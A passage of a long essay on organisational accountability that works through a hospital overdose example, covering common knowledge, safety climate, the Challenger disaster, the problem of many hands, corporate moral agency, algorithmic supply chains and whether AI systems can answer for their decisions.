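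All three understand the policy and mean well, but each gives another a reason to go on doubting. The nurse writes a two-line report because he doubts the ward manager. The ward manager leaves out the rota because she doubts the director. The director reads another two-line report and concludes that staff want protection without being candid.

A little doubt about the ward manager can be enough to make a nurse write a two-line report instead of a full one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse values a two-line report at 0, a full report at 1 if the manager protects him, and a full report at −3 if he is disciplined. If *p* is the probability that the manager will protect him, the expected value of a full report is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than 3/4. A nurse who thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager will protect him therefore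 writes two lines, even if she has already decided to protect him.

Even if the nurse knew that the ward manager was a decent person, he would still have doubts, because she will protect him only if she trusts the director. He therefore has to estimate how much she trusts the director, and she has to guess what the director believes about nurses like him.

### Common knowledge, joint commitment and interlocking intentions

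The philosopher David Lewis used the idea of common knowledge to analyse this kind of problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate without an explicit agreement. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone has reason to believe it, everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it, and so on without end. Nobody has to think through the whole series. On Lewis's analysis, one public fact can support all of it if that fact indicates to everyone both that the others have reason to believe the fact and that the matter in question is true.

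The director could make the policy common knowledge by reading it out at a meeting of the whole staff. An email would work less well, because nobody would know who else had opened it. But even at a meeting, the staff might not believe the promise. It would be more convincing if a nurse who had reported a serious error told the meeting that he kept his job and that the director used his report to change the rota. Everyone in the room would then have evidence that all three layers had honoured the policy, and would know that the others had the same evidence.

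Common knowledge explains why the nurse would be surprised if the ward manager disciplined him after all, but it does not by itself explain why he would be entitled to complain. The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert tries to explain that entitlement with the idea of a joint commitment, which she developed in *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work. Her usual example is two people walking together. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other may rebuke him, and neither can properly call off the walk alone. In Gilbert's view, they have committed themselves as a body, so each owes it to the other to do his part.

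If the hospital's staff are jointly committed to the policy, a ward manager who disciplines the nurse for an honest report breaks an obligation to him. He and his colleagues are entitled to protest. This fits accountability well because it gives people standing to question those above them. It is less clear that the staff of a large hospital make such commitments. Gilbert thinks large populations can do so if people openly express their readiness to take part, but a nurse who ticks a box on his first day may be doing so only to get paid.

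Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, explains shared intention with more ordinary concepts. In *Shared Agency* (2014), he argues that people share an intention when each intends that they do something together, partly because of the others' intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge. Two people who each intend that they paint a house together do not meet these conditions if one insists on painting it all red, the other insists on all blue, and neither will compromise.

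People in a hospital can have plans that clash in a similar way. A nurse may report near misses so that the ward can change its routines, while the ward manager collects the reports to build a case against slow staff. Both would say they support the policy. Bratman's theory is good for diagnosing this, but he designed it for small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, so it suits a ward team better than the relationship between the ward and the board. Requiring every employee to intend the hospital's goals would also be unrealistic.

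Of these three ideas, common knowledge is the one every layer needs, because the deadlock over the policy continues without it. But it isn't enough for accountability, since staff could have common knowledge that the director always breaks her promises without anyone reporting anything. People who deal with each other directly, at least, also need something like the entitlements Gilbert describes, whether or not a joint commitment creates them.

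### Safety climate in 36 factories

Research on safety climate comes closest to measuring a shared understanding across layers. A safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with goals such as speed. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. The workers rated top management's commitment to safety on one scale and their own supervisor's on another. Over the next three months, observers watched each group at seven random times and recorded how much of its behaviour was safe.

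Workers in the same plant mostly agreed about top management, and workers in the same group mostly agreed about their supervisor. Median agreement was 0.84 for top management and 0.80 for supervisors, on an index where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers often treat 0.70 as enough. Ratings of the two levels were related, with a correlation of 0.41, but were far from interchangeable.

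Safe behaviour, as recorded by observers, correlated more strongly with workers' ratings of their supervisors (0.38) than with their ratings of top management (0.20). When Zohar and Luria controlled for the group's rating of its supervisor, the rating of top management no longer made a detectable difference. They conclude that top management influences workers' behaviour entirely through supervisors. This is a strong conclusion to draw from correlations, though it helps that the observers recorded behaviour independently of the questionnaires.

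Their explanation would also apply to a hospital. Workers cannot tell which goal takes priority by reading procedures one at a time, so they watch what happens when goals conflict. If a supervisor tells them to ignore a safety procedure whenever production falls behind, they learn that safety comes second, even if top management has declared it the top priority. Similarly, a ward manager who quietly relies on nurses to skip the second check teaches them that the check is a low priority.

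Of the groups whose ratings differed most from their plant's, 84% saw their supervisor as more committed to safety than top management, so supervisors did not mainly weaken the policies they were given. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate extra caution more readily than extra haste, perhaps as long as the caution does not cost too much.

The results for written procedures are mixed. In groups whose work was more repetitive and closely specified, workers rated their supervisors as more committed to safety (a correlation of 0.33), but they agreed with each other no more than workers in other groups did (0.04). Detailed procedures may have led supervisors to take safety more seriously, but they did not give workers a more uniform picture of what their supervisor wanted.

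None of this measures common knowledge, because a group would score close to 1 for agreement even if every member trusted the supervisor and wrongly believed that the others did not. Only the workers answered the questionnaires. Zohar and Luria propose that later researchers ask supervisors about the managers above them, and someone would need answers of that kind to find the deadlock in the hospital. Beus and colleagues (2019) caution that earlier researchers had not checked whether safety climate scales measure the same thing in groups as in individuals.

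### Feeling accountable

Psychologists and management scholars have also studied felt accountability, meaning a person's expectation that an audience will evaluate what he does and reward or penalise him for it. Hall and colleagues found 234 articles on individual accountability and responsibility, including 57 empirical articles on organisations published since 1998.

The results are mixed. People who feel more accountable generally report more tension at work, but some studies find them more satisfied with their jobs and others less. In one field study, employees with low or high felt accountability did more than those in the middle to help colleagues and support their organisation beyond their core tasks, a pattern that a single average would hide.

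The questionnaire may be part of the problem. The most common scale has eight items, and only one of them ("I often have to explain why I do certain things at work") directly concerns answering for one's conduct. Others ask whether colleagues' jobs depend on the respondent's success or whether the respondent's efforts matter in the grand scheme of things. A nurse could score highly because he feels important or overburdened. *Individual Accountability in Organizations* (Baur, Frink and colleagues, 2018) presents a newer scale with three components. People who scored higher on it tended to be less anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings about tension unless the two scales measure somewhat different things.

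Even an accurate score would describe only one side of the relationship. It could show that the nurse expects questions from the ward manager, but not whether the manager plans to ask any or whether the two agree on what a good answer would be. *Unaccounted for no more*, a systematic review of managers' role in accountability, reports that managers differ in how much and in what ways they hold their subordinates to account. Two nurses on neighbouring wards could therefore be right to expect different treatment under the same policy.

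Stewart, Snyder and Kou (2021), in *We Hold Ourselves Accountable*, changed the questions from "I" to "we". One item on their scale, for example, is whether team members often explain to each other in meetings why they do certain things. They followed 65 teams of business students in Ireland through a three-month business simulation, with 253 usable respondents. Teams with a stronger sense of shared accountability halfway through later put in more effort and were more willing to keep working together, but they did not perform significantly better.

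These were small teams of equals, so the study provides little evidence about hierarchies. In a separate survey of 217 people recruited online, scores on the scale also correlated at 0.77 with commitment to the team, so shared accountability may be hard to distinguish from caring about the group.

### How colleagues make their conduct explicable

Ethnographers watch people use a shared understanding, whereas surveys record whether people think they have one. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, draw on their earlier observations of breast cancer screening and treatment planning. In the British screening programme they studied, two radiologists read each set of X-ray images. The first recorded whether to recall the patient and added a comment, sometimes a single word such as "new". The second could use the comment because both knew how a competent reader examines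 an image. The comment was an account, but it was written for a colleague rather than for the patient or a judge.

At meetings about treatment, staff from several professions spoke in a settled order. The responsible clinician summarised the case, the radiologist and pathologist presented their findings, and the clinician proposed what to do next or worked it out with the others. Nurses added details about the patient's life, and surprising results could start a debate. Most of the time, nobody had to demand explanations because giving them was part of the routine.

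Procter and colleagues connect this with a 1950s study in which the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner examined the records of a psychiatric clinic in California. Most files lacked important information, but the staff managed well because they knew the patients, the colleagues who had made the entries and how the clinic worked. Garfinkel noted that each of them also expected the others to know these things, and expected the others to expect the same of him. This is very close to Lewis's common knowledge, and the staff had it without a written policy.

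It also made the records nearly useless to anyone else, such as an auditor, who would have found gaps where the staff saw a sensible summary. Bittner later described "gambits of compliance", in which members of an organisation explain their actions in terms that everyone there recognises as serving its purposes. An honest nurse does this when he says he delayed a dose for safety. The ward manager could just as easily explain away the missing second check as "maintaining patient flow".

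### When a shared understanding shelters wrongdoing

Stewart and colleagues cite research in which agreement among coworkers that an act is wrong discouraged unethical behaviour far more than a written code of ethics did. If agreement has this much influence, it can presumably also make wrongdoing seem normal. A survey that measured only agreement would not reveal this problem. Zohar and Luria point out that workers can form a clear, shared perception that safety comes last if management consistently treats it that way.

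The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had largely followed the rules.

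Engineers had first found O-ring damage after a flight in 1981. When they found more in later years, they analysed it, classed the risk as acceptable and recorded their reasons, and the shuttle flew again. Each decision served as a precedent for the next. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Throughout, engineers and managers gave one another accounts in a form they all accepted.

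On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers attacked their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan argues that everyone involved shared a standard of argument that favoured quantitative data, and that the engineers' worries about the cold did not meet it. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute.

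Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. He and his colleagues lacked an accepted way to turn a well-founded worry into a reason for delay, or to take it past the managers who had rejected it. In the terms of the hospital example, people at NASA and Thiokol shared a bad way of arguing about hard cases.

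The managers in Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988) also understood each other well. Jackall, an American sociologist, interviewed more than 100 managers at several large companies. A former vice-president told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". Jackall found that managers passed credit up the hierarchy and details down it, which kept senior people from knowing too much about anything that might go wrong. Ambitious managers tried to get promoted before their mistakes came to light, leaving their successors to take the blame.

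These managers knew who could question whom, what an acceptable explanation sounded like and what would happen to someone who went over his boss's head. They would probably also have scored highly for felt accountability. Hall and colleagues describe related psychological experiments in which people who had to answer to an audience moved towards the views they thought it held. Jackall studied only a handful of American firms in the 1980s, so his findings may not apply to companies in general. But they show that people can share nearly everything on the list and use that shared understanding to avoid giving honest accounts.

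### Making room for challenge

A defender of shared understanding can answer that these people shared the wrong things. The managers Jackall studied agreed that the purpose of an account is to protect the boss. People at NASA and Thiokol agreed on a way of arguing that kept a serious objection from reaching the people who could act on it. An adequate shared understanding would include the right to contest the others' view of a case and to take the dispute to someone outside the layer where it began.

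This reply risks becoming empty, because if a shared understanding counts as adequate only when it produces good results, nobody could find a counterexample. The defender should therefore name something an observer can check before a disaster. She could ask what happened to the last person who disagreed, or whether a nurse can say whom he would go to if the ward manager rejected his concern. She could also find out whether that person depends on the ward manager for anything.

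NASA would have done badly on such a test. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, nobody invited a safety representative to the discussion the evening before the launch. An outsider might not have understood O-rings as well as the engineers did, but she could have asked why Thiokol had changed its position within half an hour and who else knew about it.

Outsiders need to share only part of the understanding. An inspector visiting the hospital has to agree with its staff about what accounts are for and that she may ask for one, but she is more useful if she does not share the ward's idea of a normal risk. Garrath Williams sees a similar protection in ordinary life. People belong to many institutions at once, so the demands of each have to remain justifiable when compared with those of the others. A nurse who is also a school governor may notice that his ward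 tolerates evasions that the school would not.

The ward would get little done if staff reopened every settled question on every shift, and a dissenter can be wrong. Garrath Williams emphasises that people cooperate partly because they do not have to argue about most things. The hospital could limit the disruption by leaving routine decisions alone and requiring an outside opinion when someone objects on grounds of serious harm. This would sometimes delay treatment for no benefit. The case for accepting such delays is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible.

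### Can reflection unsettle the practice?

Bernard Williams raised a deeper difficulty in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use their thick concepts without ever asking whether they should. He thought these people could have ethical knowledge. If they have a concept like chastity, for example, they can know that someone is chaste. Once they begin to reflect, they may lose confidence in the concept and stop using it. Williams concluded that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, because people lose knowledge that depends on a concept when they no longer think in its terms.

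Staff might lose confidence in "accountable" in a similar way. After years of audits, nurses might start to ask whether the word has ever meant anything except "easy to blame". They may keep filling in forms but stop admiring colleagues who own up to mistakes. A hospital that encourages people to challenge its practices will eventually prompt this question, so the remedy for Jackall's companies could weaken the practice it was supposed to protect.

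Bernard Williams doubted that modern societies could avoid reflection, and he did not recommend that people try. He thought that some thick concepts would survive it. Matthieu Queloz's *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) explains what surviving would involve. When we use a concept, we treat certain facts as reasons. The nurse, for example, treats the patient's injury as a reason to explain himself. We can also ask what reasons we have to think in those terms at all, which Queloz calls asking for "reasons for reasons". He proposes to answer by looking at the needs a concept serves.

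Accountability has a good chance of passing this test, because people who depend on strangers need to find out what those strangers did and to influence what they do next. A patient under anaesthetic has this need regardless of her opinion of audits. Particular versions may still fail. If the nurses reflect and discover that the hospital has used their reports only against them, they are right to lose confidence. To restore it, the ward manager and the director would have to start protecting people who report, in view of the other nurses, because a better definition of accountability will not be enough.

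## When many people contributed, who should answer?

Many people contributed to the overdose, including the nurse, whoever stacked the shelf, the manufacturer that designed the packaging, the ward manager who drew up the rota and the executives who set her budget. Each can truthfully say that the overdose would not have happened without the others.

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Better records of who did what would not settle how much each person should answer for.

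### The top, everyone, each contributor or the organisation

Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), compares four ways of deciding who should answer for what an organisation does.

| Who answers | In the hospital | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the top | The chief executive | Outsiders know whom to ask | She may have done nothing wrong |
| Every member | Everyone who works there | Nobody can hide behind a colleague | A cleaner answers for the rota |
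| Each contributor | The nurse, the ward manager and others, each for their own part | Blame fits conduct | Outsiders must find out who did what |
| The organisation | The hospital | It can pay, and nobody has to identify individuals | The people inside may carry on as before |

Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned soon after the company's emissions cheating came to light in 2015. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* reports that he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" in this way typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops. Making everyone answer is no better in a large organisation, though it can be fair in a small committee whose members decide together.

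Thompson argued in 1980 that both approaches distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so voluntarily. Bovens also finds individual accountability the most promising of the four, but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. That condition matters on the ward, where a nurse with no free colleague had no good way to get his work checked.

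Individuals are often easier to find than the phrase "many hands" suggests. Thompson recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody alone caused the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. He also narrows the excuse of ignorance. Any competent hospital executive knows that tired people skip checks, so she cannot plead ignorance merely because she did not foresee that this nurse would take that box.

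Thompson admits that even after everyone has accepted the blame they deserve, the harm from a disaster can exceed the sum of their faults. But it isn't obvious that the two should match. A driver who glances at his phone is equally careless whether he hits a child or hits nothing. Small faults can add up to a large harm partly through bad luck, and nobody needs to be blamed for the luck.

### Measuring a contribution

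If people should answer in proportion to their contributions, it would help to be able to measure them. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a formula:

> degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's act became decisive. Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

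Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won. One voter's switch could change the winner only after five others had switched, making the result 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have been decisive, so *k* would be 0 and each would have a degree of 1. In a 1,001–0 victory, each voter's degree is 1/501.

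Each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election has a degree of 1, so these numbers are not shares of a whole. On a simple model, the overdose happened only because the nurse took the wrong box and nobody checked it. Changing either fact would have prevented the overdose, so the wrong box and the missing check also have a degree of 1 each. If two colleagues had each told the nurse to skip the check, and either one's advice would have been enough to persuade him, then each colleague's advice would have a degree of 1/2.

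Awkwardly, this means a manager could reduce her own degree of responsibility by inviting more people to approve her decision. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often reason differently. Under a standard principle of injury law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury, and a victim may be able to recover all the damages from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

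The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, though by their own definition it should be 1, since the porch would have survived if either load had been absent. Either way, the two people get the same degree. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting contributions, so that a person's degree is the weight of her act divided by the combined weight of her act and the other changes needed to make it decisive. This would not separate these two people, because neither load needs any other change. A later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), gives a similarly odd result, in which a voter with a single vote has a degree of 1/2 even if an ally controls 1,000 votes,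 provided the ally can split them evenly between the candidates.

To take account of what people know, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame:

> degree of blame = the sum, over every situation the person considered possible, of its probability × the person's degree of responsibility in it

They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

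Suppose the hospital nurse thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that he had the wrong box. If giving the drug would be decisive in that case, his degree of blame is 0.02. But if he should have known from three recent mix-ups that the chance was 1 in 5, his degree of blame is 0.2. The formula cannot determine which probability to use, as Chockler and Halpern recognise when they imagine a lawyer arguing that a doctor should have known about a drug's side effects. Somebody has to judge how much a person in that job ought to have known.

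Duties are missing too. Suppose a second nurse was free after all but stayed chatting in the corridor, and a patient's visitor noticed the unfamiliar box and said nothing. If either could have prevented the overdose by speaking up, both silences have a degree of 1. Yet checking the drug was the nurse's job, not the visitor's. Someone could leave the visitor out of the model, but only because they had already decided that he owed the patient less.

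Chockler and Halpern say that their measure deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgement requires, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. Measuring criticality is still useful. A hospital could use the measure to find the places where one slip is enough to injure a patient and add safeguards there, but it would still have to decide who should have added them earlier.

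### When nobody is responsible

Dividing responsibility by contribution can also leave nobody responsible, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void in *Voids or Fragmentation*. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct helped cause the outcome, and she had an alternative less likely to contribute to it.

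They give the example of two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each friend picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have lowered the chance of this by choosing the other place, so neither is responsible. Something similar could have happened on the ward if a pharmacist and a porter each had to put one strength of the drug on one of two shelves, without knowing which shelf the other would use. The boxes might have ended up together through nobody's fault.

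But the friends forgot to agree on a place, and somebody at the hospital failed to tell the pharmacist and the porter where to put the boxes. These voids exist only if we consider the final choices and ignore who set up those choices. Looking further back will not always reveal a fault, but it is sensible to try before concluding that nobody is responsible.

Braham and van Hees also describe fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, an economics department's hiring committee is tied between Ben and Alice, who are both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, and only the chair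 is responsible for both features.

Their main result is that, for a large class of decision procedures, an organisation can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation or has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever everyone else does. Few hospitals have a dictator, so a hospital that wants each feature of an outcome to have somebody responsible for it should expect different people to be responsible for different features.

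That seems acceptable. The nurse can answer for going ahead without the check, the ward manager for the rota and an executive for buying those boxes. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows the relevant facts and has reasonable alternatives, so real organisations may have more voids than their model suggests. They also set aside formal roles and offices, which are among an organisation's main tools for making sure somebody answers.

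### Can the organisation itself be accountable?

People usually think of blame as passing between individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers have mostly discussed responsibility among friends, neighbours, co-workers and family members. A hospital is not an individual, but it signs contracts, owns buildings and still exists after everyone who worked there has left.

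Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that some groups also have judgements that are not simply the sum of their members' judgements. Suppose three executives must decide whether wards should stock both strengths of the drug. They agree to stock both only if wards need both at night, staff can tell the boxes apart, and a second check will catch any remaining mistakes.

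| | Needed at night? | Can staff tell them apart? | Will the check work? | Stock both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second executive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third executive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the reasons and follows them, it adopts a policy that all three members oppose. If it votes directly on the policy, it rejects it but cannot give the board a reason, because a majority accepts each point in the policy's favour. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that meets a few modest conditions, such as treating all members equally, can guarantee consistent group judgements. A committee that has to justify itself consistently must therefore sometimes accept conclusions that its members reject.

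According to Braham and van Hees, Pettit concludes that no member of such a committee is individually responsible for the policy. This is doubtful, because each question passed by two votes to one, so every "yes" was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. Any of the three could have stopped the policy by voting "no" throughout. Pettit could reply that this would have meant lying about their views, which is not a reasonable alternative. But an executive could also have voted honestly and then pointed out that the committee was about to adopt a policy none of them believed in.

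The committee's view can still differ from its members' views, and some philosophers think this is enough to make an organisation a moral agent. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has reasons of its own because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. An executive might vote for a deal because she wants a promotion, while the company makes it to increase profits. Pettit has argued that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does.

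Manuel Velasquez replied to French in 1983 that whoever is morally responsible for an act must both form the intention and carry it out with a body they control. A company acts only through other people's bodies. He later treated talk of corporate intentions as a figure of speech. David Rönnegard defends a similar view in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015). Both also worry that penalties on a company unfairly hurt shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong.

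Velasquez and Rönnegard have a good case against blaming a company as we blame a person, since only a hospital's staff, not the hospital itself, can feel guilty. But accountability as a mechanism doesn't require guilt. Through its representatives, a hospital can explain what it did, answer questions, compensate the patient and buy different boxes. It is often the only party that still can, because the manager who wrote the rota may have moved abroad. A hospital can therefore be accountable in Bovens's sense even if it is never to blame in the way a person is.

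### Does blaming the firm let individuals escape?

Critics of corporate responsibility also fear that people will use the firm to avoid personal blame, and there is some evidence for this. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements that American federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014 instead of taking them to trial. Prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of these cases.

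Prosecutors may have settled with companies because they lacked the evidence to convict individuals, so the figure does not show that the agreements protected anyone. Volkswagen's case shows that a legal system can pursue both a company and its employees. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and received a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. American courts imprisoned two of its employees, and a German court convicted four former managers and engineers in 2025. Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, went on trial in Germany in 2024, nine years after he resigned.

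Pettit worries that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to set up organisations in which each of them does too little to deserve much blame. Thompson's position is the most sensible. He accepts legal and financial penalties for organisations and objects only to penalising the organisation alone, because that either blames all its members equally or excuses them all.

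### Software and its makers

Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revises those barriers for machine learning, in which developers train software on data instead of writing out every rule.

| Barrier | In 1996 | What machine learning adds |
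|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams, borrowed code and hardware all contribute | Developers also reuse other people's datasets and trained models |
| "Bugs" | Developers treat errors as inevitable | They can call wrong predictions a normal part of statistics |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which cannot bear blame | They can blame chance or a known error rate |
| Ownership without liability | Firms own software but disclaim the harm it does | Firms cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out |

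Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, its developers can say they expected it to be wrong 6% of the time. If it does worse than 94%, they can call the shortfall a bug. By switching between these excuses, they might never have to answer for a missed tumour. But people decided that 94% was good enough, and a forum can ask them to explain that decision.

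The barriers to accountability can change. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists came to expect developers to correct for bias in predictions, though they could have dismissed it as inevitable because the data reflect a biased history. Whether an error is excusable depends partly on what other people in the field will accept.

Nissenbaum wrote mostly about software that one organisation assembled and sold. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that this picture is out of date. Many businesses now rent AI over the internet. The provider runs the model on its own machines and keeps control of it, while the customer builds it into a product. A company that sells exam-monitoring software to universities, for example, may be repackaging Amazon's facial recognition. The same large provider may also supply several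 other parts of the supply chain, such as the servers the product runs on.

The older problem was finding the right people within a firm, but in a supply chain even the right firm may be hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of the chain any one participant can see. A hospital that rents dosing software may not know whose model the software uses, and the model's provider may not know that a hospital is using it. Providers usually do little to check who their customers are or what they intend to do. The chain also keeps changing, so a list of its members can soon be wrong.

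If nobody can trace a fault along the chain, blame may settle on whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light in the control room had led them to think that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar pattern, "the human user as scapegoat", and cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

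Later experiments partly support Elish. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. The human nearest to an accident does sometimes deserve the blame. A nurse who confirms a dose chosen by software is a crumple zone if she sees only the final number and cannot check it. But if the screen warns her that the dose is ten times the usual one and she dismisses the warning without reading it, she should answer for that.

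The law has begun to weaken the barrier of ownership without liability. The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one if the person shows that it is likely. Horizon's postmasters faced nearly the opposite presumption. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

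### Answering without being to blame

A person can owe an account of an outcome without being to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues allow that someone who did not directly cause a harm may still have to answer for it, because of her position, her ability to explain or her capacity to pay. The problem of many hands looks harder if only those to blame can owe an account, because the patient would then have to wait until somebody had divided up the blame, which may never happen.

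Suppose the hospital had put one executive in charge of medication safety before the overdose. She would owe the patient an explanation even if she had done her job well. She would collect accounts from the nurse, the pharmacy and the ward manager, and explain how their actions combined. The patient could put every question to one person. The hospital could also pay compensation without waiting to find out who was at fault. It would still have to work out who was to blame, and might find that several people deserve a little blame or that nobody does.

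Garrath Williams observes that people usually consent to their roles, and that institutions give them the authority and information to carry those roles out. A hospital executive who accepted her job on those terms cannot fairly object to being asked to explain an overdose, even if other people caused it. She can fairly object if she has no access to the pharmacy's records or no power to change what the hospital buys, because the hospital has then made her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

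Thompson might object to separating accountability from responsibility, since he thinks the two should match. He argues that people respond better to incentives when they are held accountable for things they could reasonably think are their responsibility. His own proposal shows how to meet this objection. After a disaster, he would assign named individuals to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects, or recommend corrections. If they neglect this job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contribute to the next failure. The hospital's executive would likewise be to blame if she heard about the boxes and did nothing.

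Even an inquiry that intends to excuse everyone needs to name people and find out who made which decisions and what else they could have done. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. In its report, the commission attributed the disaster partly to a "failure of imagination" and described information that had not been shared, without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson complains that readers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

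Appointing someone to answer works best where one organisation has authority over all the contributors. A hospital can order its pharmacy to explain itself to the executive, but it can demand an explanation from the company that trained the model in its dosing software only if a contract or a law gives it that right. Nobody has authority over a whole supply chain, so if patients are to have someone to question, legislators will probably have to decide which firm must answer to them and give that firm the right to demand explanations from its suppliers.

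## Could an AI system meet the conditions for being held to account?

Suppose that software had chosen the patient's dose and the nurse had only confirmed it. The software contains a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, so after the overdose the board can type in questions and read fluent replies. One reply might be that the software misread the patient's weight and will ask for confirmation in future. The minutes would then record questions, answers and a promise to improve, but the board might not have held anyone to account.

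### Four degrees of taking part

An AI system could take part in accountability in four degrees, each more demanding than the one before.

| Degree | In the hospital | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thing examined | Engineers test the software on old cases | Nothing, as long as people can inspect it |
| Source of evidence | The board reads the software's record of the doses it compared | Records or output reliable enough to support a conclusion |
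| Respondent | The software explains the dose, takes follow-up questions and chooses doses differently afterwards | An ability to respond to questions and criticism, and enough continuity to do so |
| Bearer of blame | The patient resents the software, and her resentment is fair | On most accounts, an understanding of moral demands, and perhaps a capacity to suffer |

Much of what people call AI accountability treats the system only as a thing to examine. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the usual phases of accountability to an AI agent and adds a last step, updating the agent. When Kun describes how this would work in practice, however, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, such as its developers, which makes the developers the actors.

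Organisations can also become very good at examining systems and collecting evidence without anyone answering for the result. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, calls the ability to reconstruct a decision "auditability". A company that uses software to screen job applicants may archive the data, record which version of the model it used and note when each manager intervened, even though each person can explain only their own part. Heilbrunn claims that accountability decreases as traceability increases, but he gives examples rather than measurements, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

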